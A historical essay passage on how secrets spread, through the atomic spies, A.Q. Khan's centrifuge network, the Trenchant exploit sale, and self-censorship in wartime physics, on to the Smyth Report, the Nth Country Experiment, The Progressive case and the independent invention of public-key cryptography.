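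One source in the 1944 messages had the covername "Rest". In August 1949, the FBI and British intelligence matched his movements and background to Fuchs, who by then headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory. They could not use the decrypts in court without revealing to Moscow that its cipher had been broken, so they needed a confession. James Skardon of MI5, the British security service, told Fuchs he was certain of his guilt without explaining why, and let him believe he might keep his job if he admitted it. Fuchs confessed after several interviews, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years. His information led the FBI to Gold. Gold's information led it to Greenglass and then to Greenglass's sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, whom the United States executed in 1953.

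Venona also exposed Hall, but he did not confess when the FBI questioned him. The government still refused to reveal the decrypts, so it did not prosecute him, and the public learned about him only in 1995.

The codebreakers' agency, AFSA (1950), a forerunner of the NSA, claimed in an internal memo of August 1950 that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring, but Hall was still free. The congressional study published the following April did not include him among its known spies either.

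### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Every estimate of how much time spies saved the Soviet programme depends on a guess about what Soviet scientists would have done without them.

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had sped up the Soviet atomic project by 18 months or more. Its staff based this partly on American experience. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, because nobody knew which would work best. Gaseous diffusion proved far superior, and Fuchs knew that process well, so Soviet managers could avoid some expensive mistakes. The staff thought that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had started with the same information.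 They had no Soviet records and did not know about Hall. They also counted what Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, knew, though they had no proof that he had passed on anything before he left. Other guesses from the time varied widely. The New York Times science writer William Laurence reported that Fuchs's former colleagues thought he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year, while Laurence himself thought three years and possibly ten.

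The historian David Holloway, who had much better evidence, concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which would mean that spying saved it two to three years. Soviet physicists had already made good progress on chain reactions between 1939 and 1941, and the country had strong radiochemists and engineers. The Soviet Union also tested an improved bomb of its own design in September 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate, although the designers had by then learned a lot from copying the American design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts a similar figure but calls it a subjective guess.

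Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spies saved any time. According to the same essay, he argues that Soviet managers checked and rechecked the stolen material because they feared that the FBI had planted it and had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, saw the intelligence, but most of his staff did not know it existed. He could give a team a problem that a spy had already answered and compare the two results. If they matched, he could trust both the team and the spy. This check was valuable, but his staff still had to do much of the work. Having both Hall's and Fuchs's accounts of the bomb also helped, because two men who did not know about each other were less likely to supply the same false design.

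Gordin's argument probably goes too far if it means that espionage saved no time at all, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. A stronger reason for a low estimate is that fuel production, rather than design, may have determined when the bomb was ready. If design and fuel production start together, the bomb is ready when the slower one is finished. If the design would take four years and the fuel five, a spy who delivers the whole design on the first day saves no time. The Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore, partly because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply. In a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a writer who appears to be Wellerstein calls this shortage the main factor in the programme's timing and leans towards thinking that the bomb would have arrived at about the same date without espionage.

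But the spies may also have sped up fuel production. They supplied information about reactors and uranium plants, and the bomb design affected which fuel the programme could use. The poor Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, whereas separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb needs a more complicated design than the simplest uranium bomb, and Fuchs and Hall had supplied that design. One to three years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved, with the lower end more likely if ore was the main obstacle.

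Gordin concedes that the stolen material "surely saved much uncertainty". That could matter even if the date of the test stayed the same, because a government confident of getting a weapon can plan around it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of Stalin, who refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. By then, though, Communists had also won the Chinese civil war, and American combat troops had left South Korea.

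### Khan's centrifuge documents

Unlike Fuchs and Hall, who spied for one state, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took documents for one state and later sold their contents to three others.

The documents described gas centrifuges, which separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. An engineer had already brought knowledge of this technology from the Soviet Union to the West. According to *Inference*, the Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, and put him to work on centrifuges. He developed a far more efficient machine, and after his release in 1956 he joined the centrifuge industry in the West.

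In 1972 Khan took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering firm that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help the country build one. That autumn FDO sent him to Urenco's plant at Almelo for about two weeks to translate German reports on its newest centrifuge. When he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he had copies of designs and the names of about a hundred companies that supplied parts and materials.

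The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the designs. Pakistani buyers learned from it which firms already made parts to the required standard, and many of those parts were not yet subject to export controls. Khan ran the enrichment plant that Pakistan then built at Kahuta, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1983, a Dutch court had sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

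Khan also sold centrifuge technology to other states. Iran received drawings and parts from his network in the late 1980s and again in the 1990s. Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when Khan was exposed, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. Libya, the biggest customer, bought centrifuges, ordered parts for thousands more, and received documents for a nuclear warhead, apparently of Chinese origin. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later took back much of the confession, and how far Pakistan's army approved of the sales is still in dispute.

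Khan sold the same designs to Iran and later to Libya. The buyers got very different results (Libya never had a working plant), but once a single employee had taken the documents home, the Netherlands and its partners could not control who received the designs next.

### Peter Williams and the exploit broker

Resale was much faster in a recent case. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining what became Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes hacking tools and sells them only to the US government and selected allies.

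From April 2022 Williams stole at least eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which advertises that its customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The same day, the Treasury identified the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the Treasury said that the firm had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

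*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, gives the fullest account of what Williams did. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the broker under the name John Taylor. He signed a contract for each tool, the first worth about $240,000. Some of the contracts promised further payments if he kept the tool working after software makers changed their products, so the broker was buying some of his skill as well as the files.

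In October 2024, the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It had just made Williams general manager, and it had him oversee the investigation. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the network, but that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. Early in 2025, Williams suspended a subordinate, and the company then fired him. The man later learned that the company had suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denies doing. In June 2025, Williams signed another contract, for $500,000. According to the Department of Justice, he kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him. He confessed that August, when agents showed him their evidence.

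The harm is hard to measure. Williams estimated that two of the tools had cost his employer about $35 million, and prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution. The judge later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the tools would reach a foreign government. But Williams had found that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russians, so he knew it was spreading, and he kept selling.

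The tools may have spread further. In 2025 Google found an iPhone-hacking toolkit called Coruna in the hands of Russian spies and then of Chinese criminals. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) points out that naming Williams as the source is speculation.

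### Trusted people and missed warnings

The atomic spies mostly acted from belief. Hall wanted the Soviet Union to be safe from nuclear blackmail at a future peace conference. May took $500 and Greenglass $850, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that Soviet officers pressed small sums on their agents mainly to compromise them. Khan began as a nationalist and later made money from his network, while Williams sold secrets for money from the start. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that motives differ because penalties do. When spies may face decades in prison or death, only desperate or irrational people spy for money, whereas thieves in private industry face lighter sentences. Williams's sentence was half as long as Fuchs's, which fits this explanation. But he earned more than $2.25 million from his job during the years of the thefts, so a high salary is not much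 protection against theft.

The people around these spies did not see them as risks. Fuchs was known for obeying security rules scrupulously. But there had been warnings. In 1941 the British government knew of a report by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, that called him a communist, but it had no way to check the claim. It still assured the Manhattan Project in writing that he was trustworthy, and the Americans, dealing with a sovereign ally, did not ask what the assurance was based on. His name was also in a notebook among the papers from the 1945 Canadian spy case, but according to Time's *SPIES*, nobody made the connection for years. In early 1947 the American delegate Bernard Baruch reportedly told Congress that Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were using phrases and asking questions that could only have come from inside information. British police arrested Fuchs three years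 later.

Dutch officials had warnings about Khan. A colleague at FDO, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and told his superiors, and later lost his job. In October 1975, after Khan asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, FDO moved him away from centrifuge work but did not dismiss him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If that is true, the authorities took the warning seriously but misjudged the risk of leaving him free.

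The people who missed these signs can be judged too harshly, because most people who show such signs are not spies. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union. Suppose the figure were exactly one in a thousand, every spy had a suspicious political tie, and 5 percent of loyal employees had one too. A security officer who investigated everyone with such a tie would then find about 50 loyal people for each spy. Excluding all of them would have deprived the wartime project of scientists it badly needed. Trenchant has less of an excuse, because the company knew that somebody had taken its code and still let a man with access to all of it oversee the inquiry.

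The evidence against these spies came from the receiving end, through intercepted messages or goods on their way to another buyer, and not from employers watching them at work. Codebreakers found Fuchs and Hall, and a defecting Soviet cipher clerk exposed May. Western intelligence services uncovered Khan's sales by following his network, and Trenchant learned of its loss from the FBI. A state that kept its messages secure and resold nothing would have left far less evidence.

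## What outsiders can work out without access

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a secret without a spy or a leaker. They can notice that a rival has stopped publishing, read what its government chooses to release, see a weapon go off, or reason from the open scientific literature. All four are well documented in the history of nuclear weapons, and the earliest case began before any government had a bomb project.

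### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep nuclear research from dangerous governments years before anyone knew how to release the energy in an atom. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed his campaign from letters and interviews. In 1933 Szilard, a refugee in England, realized that if a particle struck an atomic nucleus and released two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and so on in a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Britain's leading physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

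At the end of 1938, scientists in Europe discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it prudent to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it safer to assume that one would happen.

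On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French team reported in Nature that fission does release neutrons.

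Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers, and at the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

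Joliot-Curie cabled back, "my opinion is to publish now". He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues doubted that every laboratory would respect a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected manuscripts passing around four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The secret even seemed to be out already, because an American news release had wrongly stated that a group in Washington had reported the neutrons. Szilard explained the mistake, but the French team still refused. In the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth attributed the refusal to a single letter in the Physical Review. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because it draws on the French team's own recollections.

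The French had reason to doubt the pact. If ten laboratories each had a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would was only about 35 percent. A laboratory that expected somebody to break the agreement had good reason to publish first.

On 22 April Nature printed the French team's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Both countries then began official research. Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". That may be generous, since two teams had found the neutrons within weeks of each other and others would probably have followed.

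### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Lew Kowarski, a member of the French team, called the team's earlier exchange of results with Fermi "a kind of collaboration by publication" in an interview in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. In April 1940, when Szilard raised the issue of publication with the government's uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

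In February, Szilard had already asked the Physical Review to hold back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, asked him too.

Of the two papers, the one on carbon was more worth hiding. According to Weart, French, German and Soviet groups worked out for themselves that a reactor was possible with the right material, so withholding Szilard's calculations kept little from them. The carbon measurement was much harder to make, and when German physicists tried it later in 1940, they got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure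 might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also kept the figure from the British, who likewise thought carbon an unlikely choice.

In June 1940 the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made a new element from uranium and had not seen what it might mean for a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organizing a system in which journal editors sent doubtful papers to a committee of scientists, which released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Weart dates his first proposal to about the beginning of June, while Smyth's official history puts it at a meeting in April. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. This mattered to young physicists, who needed publications to establish themselves. Szilard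 had even suggested paying them for withholding their work. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, it sent two letters to the Physical Review, and according to Inference (2021), their details stayed unpublished until after the war.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and many American physicists now felt close to war. His plan was also easier to enforce, because it required the cooperation of only a few editors, while Szilard's had required every laboratory in several countries to keep quiet. One of those editors, John Tate of the Physical Review, handled nearly all important American physics papers.

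### What the silence told Flerov

Journal subscribers could see the effect of the "voluntary censorship," which American scientific bodies announced openly. Time reported during the war that the Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He knew the field well, having discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by anything. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge him to restart Soviet research. The story comes from Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, and the Nuclear Museum also lists letters from him to Stalin and Igor Kurchatov in 1942.

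Flerov correctly concluded that there was a secret bomb project, but the silence in the journals was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight, because physicists who had moved to radar would also have stopped publishing on fission. Suppose he had put the chance of a project at 10 percent before he checked the journals, and that such a silence was five times as likely with a project as without one. He should then have raised his estimate to about 36 percent, which would justify a warning to Stalin but fall well short of proof.

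The letter also deserves little of the credit for the Soviet bomb. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The archive summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria attributes Stalin's first small programme, in late 1942 and early 1943, to both his scientists and his spies. Open publication had already prompted warnings before physicists drew more attention to the subject by ceasing to publish. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* cited recent research, most of it published abroad, to argue for military work on atomic energy.

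### What Hiroshima revealed

Before August 1945 nobody outside the bomb project could be sure that an atomic bomb would work. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie had all thought one unlikely, at least for many years. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the official history, said in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that scientists everywhere knew the basic principles by 1940 but did not know whether they could yield a weapon of practical military value. The bombing of Hiroshima answered that question. Smyth called this "the great disclosure" and thought that any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could then eventually make a bomb.

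Knowing that a bomb can be built first affects whether a government funds the work. If a bomb project costs 10 units and success is worth 30, it is worth starting only if the chance of success is above one in three. A cautious minister in 1940 might have guessed one in five and refused. After Hiroshima, a minister in a country with good engineers could reasonably have guessed far higher.

Knowing that a rival has succeeded also affects how long scientists persist after failures. Suppose they can think of five equally promising methods, and believe there is a 50% chance that exactly one works and a 50% chance that none does. After four methods fail, they should give the fifth only a one in six chance, and many governments would stop there. But if they know that a rival succeeded with one of the five, they can conclude from the same four failures that the fifth works.

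The rival might have used a sixth method, and observers can't tell from a bright flash which method produced it. A second country might still have to pay for several attempts at once, as the Americans did when they built three kinds of uranium plant. It also needs the factories and the uranium.

Secrecy can't hide the fact that a weapon works once a government has used it. The survivors and the enemy's government have seen the result, and the attacker usually wants them to understand it. President Truman announced that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic on the day it was dropped. A government could hide the fact only if it never used or mentioned the weapon, but then the weapon wouldn't deter anyone.

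### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government released Smyth's history of the atomic bomb project, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. Smyth had been working on it since the previous year. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other case in which a government published a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

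Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, wanted the Smyth Report published because they thought citizens could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. General Groves wanted it to define what former workers could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, but everything else was still secret, and his foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more faced penalties under the Espionage Act. Groves feared that without a clear line the secrets would get out through many small leaks, so he preferred to release some of them and protect the rest.

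In the spring of 1945, Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up rules for what the Smyth Report could include. Information was allowed if it was already known, fairly obvious or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. J. Robert Oppenheimer disliked the draft chapters on Los Alamos because the censors had removed so much of the laboratory's real work. Smyth later said he had left out, for example, the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge and an unexpected effect that nearly stopped the plutonium plant at Hanford. Readers didn't need these details to understand the project, but they would have been very useful to an engineer trying to copy it.

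The British disliked the plan and agreed only under pressure. Some critics thought the report revealed too much and would help the Soviet Union. Truman approved the release.

Princeton University Press printed 60,000 copies of the Smyth Report in September 1945 and sold them all on the first day. Translations into Russian and other languages soon followed. Graham (2025) argues in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* that the report was an intelligence operation that misled other countries by dwelling on physics, when the hardest problems lay in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. The physicist von Hippel replied in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that its contents were accurate and that its purpose was to show where secrecy began.

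Von Hippel is right that a selective account is different from a false one, but the Smyth Report did emphasize physics. Rebecca Press Schwartz, who wrote a dissertation on the report, argues that it did so because basic physics was the easiest part to release safely and because Smyth, a physicist, found it the most interesting. Wellerstein accepts both reasons and thinks historians have underrated the second. If they are right, the report may have misled some readers without anyone intending to deceive them.

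It is hard to say how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11* that Soviet bomb designers read it, and that a Russian edition was available by late 1946. They also cite Michael Gordin's point that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so even with full American details, Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials. Smyth thought nobody could separate the effect of his report from that of the spies, and that neither mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. The discovery of the spies removed his last doubts about publishing. This defence applies only to the Soviet Union, because countries that had no spy at Los Alamos could also read the report.

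Smyth also pointed out that the Soviet Union quickly built a hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, even though the United States had released no official account of it. The comparison isn't a clean test of the effect of publication, because Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb.

In late 1945 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, tested Groves's boundary by setting out to explain the bomb in technical detail from published literature and first principles. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they hoped to prove that there was no secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes how their manuscript became a test of what scientists could say in public. Mark Goodman, whose father was the youngest of the nine, wrote in a comment on Graham's article that security concerns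 delayed the book from 1946 to 1948. He added that the government did not censor it, but somebody persuaded the physicists to drop one especially sensitive topic. They had evidently worked out enough without access to secret information to worry security officials.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials later paid for a controlled version of what the Pennsylvania group had tried. By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested atomic bombs, and analysts worried about which country would be next, a question they called the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive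 (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the experiment.

The three men had to design a weapon powerful enough to have a "significant effect" on a small nation's foreign relations. They could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give them hints. They still needed clearances for nuclear weapons information, because anything useful they invented would be Restricted Data.

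The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the project took about three years and roughly three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Nobody built or exploded the device. The two men judged their design credible without a test, but learned what the experts thought only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The Department of Energy has blacked out the report's main conclusions, so outsiders can't check how the laboratory reached that verdict.

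The experiment doesn't show that any few physics graduates could produce a bomb, although people often cite it as proof. When asked, Frank rejected even the weaker claim that any three physicists could have done it. Livermore had selected its staff strictly, and he put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had powerful computers and a good technical library. They reported finding "possible security leak[s]" in the open literature and at the laboratory itself, so they may have had information that the rules were meant to exclude. One team's success also can't show how many similar teams would fail.

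Most importantly, the experiment produced a document and left out the work of turning a design into a working weapon. The laboratory estimated that the plants for making the bomb's fuel would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The experiment also left out the choices a real government would make. The physicists chose the more difficult of two known types of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting, and two reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have preferred quicker results.

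The experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s talented outsiders could design a first-generation bomb without stolen documents. The designers listed "knowing that a bomb could be built" among their advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, along with 20 years of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Frank told audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only open sources, and it had succeeded. Those would have been two of the most useful facts for a government deciding whether to start a weapons programme.

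### The Progressive case

The physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he said of the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect." The U.S. government tried to protect that secret in court in 1979, after the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article about it for The Progressive.

Morland had little training in physics. Wilson notes that one of the encyclopedia articles he used was by Edward Teller, who had helped to work out the bomb's key concept. Morland combined such reading with his interviews into a single explanation. No one gave him a secret document, but his discovery wasn't fully independent, because some of the people he talked to knew the answer and may have steered him towards it without meaning to.

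The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. On 2 March 1979 officials met the editors, told them that it contained Restricted Data, and offered to rewrite it. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret so easily. The magazine refused the offer. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) records that Judge Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. On 28 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*).

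To win the injunction, the government had to show that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous. Its witnesses therefore swore in affidavits that Morland had got points right and that the article contained properly classified information. The magazine later printed excerpts as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Before the lawsuit, readers would have had only a journalist's theory, with no simple way to tell whether it or any competing theory was right. By suing, the government singled out Morland's theory as the right one. Silence would have left readers guessing, but it would also have left the magazine free to print the article.

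The case encouraged other people to look for the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, pointing out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) reports that seven newspapers then published it. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he answered in a classified opinion, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes the defendants were not allowed to read. By the magazine's count in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the court record already contained more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had revealed parts of the supposed secret.

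Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described what he had worked out about the hydrogen bomb in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. On 16 September *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the whole letter. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive* and gave the letter's publication as its reason. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, suggests that the government also wanted to avoid a long and unpopular trial. Both explanations are plausible, because an injunction against one magazine was of little use once a newspaper had printed similar information, and a trial would have produced more testimony about what was correct.

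The Progressive published Morland's article in November, after court orders had blocked it for about six months. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000. Harris (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's history in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, describes a pattern from the 1970s onwards in which the authorities' efforts to hide bomb designs drew more attention to them.

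The government had argued that the article would help more countries get the hydrogen bomb. By 1979 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested one, so other governments already knew it could work. Morland's explanation might have saved them some time in finding the basic idea, but they would still have had a great deal to do. At the end of the three-year Livermore project, Dobson and Selden reported that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

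## Cryptography, a field that governments tried to keep secret

A new method for making or breaking codes is much easier to put to use than knowledge of how a hydrogen bomb works, because a programmer can often turn the method into software. Until the 1970s, most advanced research in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, took place inside agencies such as the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. University researchers then began publishing their own work, and the NSA tried several ways to hold them back.

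### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

In older ciphers the sender and the receiver use the same secret key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography gives each person two linked keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the private key can decrypt the result. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the private key depends on the primes themselves. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but someone who sees only 3,233 has to search for the two factors. Products in common use now have 617 digits, and no publicly known method can factor one on an ordinary computer in any useful time. The owner of a private key can also sign a document with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

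James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, got the idea from a wartime American report on telephone security. It described a scheme in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so the caller needed no key. In January 1970 Ellis showed that a cipher could in principle work the same way, but he had no mathematical function that would do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. He worked it out at home one evening and had to remember it overnight, because he could not write down secret work there. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

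Outsiders found the same things within a few years.

| Step | At GCHQ, in secret | In public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption is possible without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A working method based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
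| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Between 3 months and nearly 3 years |

The table slightly overstates GCHQ's lead because it uses publication dates. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had devised a weaker scheme by the autumn of 1974, less than five years after Ellis, but no journal printed it until 1978. In Merkle's scheme, an eavesdropper has to do roughly the square of the users' work. If the users each take a million steps, the eavesdropper needs about a trillion.

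None of these people worked from a leak. GCHQ got little from its lead, because the calculations were slow and expensive on the computers of the early 1970s. Williamson delayed writing up his key exchange partly because he had begun to doubt the whole theory, and he had few colleagues he could discuss it with. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA but did not publicly acknowledge the invention until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the method had been in print for 21 years, so GCHQ was mainly keeping secret who had thought of it first.

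### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the NSA had a much longer lead with a method of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for unclassified use. By 1974 its designers knew of the method, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key.

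IBM arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack but did not explain why it had chosen them. The NSA had helped review the design, and critics suspected it of planting a hidden weakness. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reason in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had decided that explaining the tables would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries.

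Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who worked in Israel, published the technique in 1990, 16 years after IBM had found it. They noticed that small changes to the tables made DES much easier to break, which suggested that its designers had known about the technique. Their best attack on the full cipher needed 2^47 chosen messages, or about 140 trillion, so it was not a practical threat.

The secret probably lasted longer than GCHQ's because few academics were trying to break ciphers of this kind in the 1970s, while the problem of sharing keys was attracting talented outsiders. The secrecy also left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher named FEAL that turned out to be very weak against differential attacks.

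### How the NSA tried to hold the field

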